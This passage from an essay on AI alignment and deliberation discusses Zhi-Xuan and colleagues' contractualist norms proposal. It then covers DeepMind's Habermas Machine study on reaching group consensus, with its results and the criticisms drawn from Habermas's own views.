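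This changes the question that developers ask people. A customer might prefer a pharmacist to say that a herbal remedy works, but would probably agree that pharmacists shouldn't say so when it doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current training methods confuse these two kinds of judgement. Asking about the role invites people to think about what pharmacists are for, which is reasoning about an end, though a limited one.

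The proposal also changes how a system handles conflicts between people. Suppose 100 people would each gain 1 from reading a neighbour's medical records out of curiosity, and the neighbour would lose 50. Publishing the records would therefore produce a net gain of 50. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a contractualist approach, based on principles that each person could accept. On that approach, the neighbour's objection to open records is far stronger than any one reader's objection to privacy, however many readers there are.

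Developers would probably train the system by rewarding answers that follow the agreed norms, which would bring maximization back, since the system would then maximize a score for following them. Gabriel warns that it may be hard to guarantee that a system trained by optimization respects rights. The most promising method, optimizing within constraints, requires designers to specify the constraints fully in advance, and even then the system tends to respect them only approximately. Still, the agreed norms, unlike θ, are public, and people can criticize them and reopen the negotiation. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a research agenda, and most of the negotiating has yet to happen.

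### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system to help people agree and named it after Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system on 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion, usually with reasons. The system drafted statements for the group, the members ranked them, and each member then wrote a private criticism of the winning statement. The system used the criticisms to draft new statements, which the members ranked again.

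One language model writes a set of candidate statements, and a second predicts, from each member's paragraph, how that person would rank them. The system then holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statement.

In one experiment, 75 groups chose between the machine's statement and one written by a group member. The researchers had trained these members, who weren't professional mediators, to mediate and offered them a bonus for winning. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also preferred the revised statements to the first drafts about two-thirds of the time, and a further experiment confirmed that the criticisms themselves had improved the statements.

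More strikingly, people changed their minds. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions, without a mediator. The machine's drafts also reflected minority views. Dissenters made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and their views got a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revised ones. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

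Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine has little to do with Habermas. He wanted people to exchange arguments, but the machine's participants write and rank alone while it predicts their preferences. Habermas also wrote in 2022 that consensus was "unattainable" and valued deliberation as a way of testing claims, whereas the machine always produces a statement for the group to endorse. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises similar doubts about the kind of agreement it generates. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's point: for Habermas, openness to agreement makes discussion possible but is not its goal. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* adds that the designers built the machine to bring people together and then counted their coming together as success.

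Tessler and his colleagues partly anticipated this. They say that a statement can record a settled disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. They also admit that the machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. The criticism about measurement is harder to answer, because the study shows that people moved closer together, but not that they ended up with better reasons for their views. Still, the participants gave reasons and responded to criticism in writing, which the owner of the off-switch cannot do.

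Palomo Hernández also calls the machine's idea of fairness utilitarian. That description fits an earlier version, which added up predicted levels of agreement, better than the version in the 2024 study. Suppose three people would rate statement A at 6 and statement B at 5, while two would rate A at 1 and B at 5. If the ratings are added, B wins by 25 to 20. If each person ranks the statements instead, A wins by three votes to two. The 2024 machine uses rankings, so its results don't depend on one person's 6 meaning the same as another's. It still optimizes, because it selects the statement with the best predicted support, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. But it optimizes over wordings, and the participants remain free to reject the result.

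Using that freedom takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. A representative would need a model of what its owner thinks, which brings back most of the problems of inferring θ. It could also meet an argument its owner had never considered, and she would have to read that argument herself to find out whether it would change her mind about what she wants.
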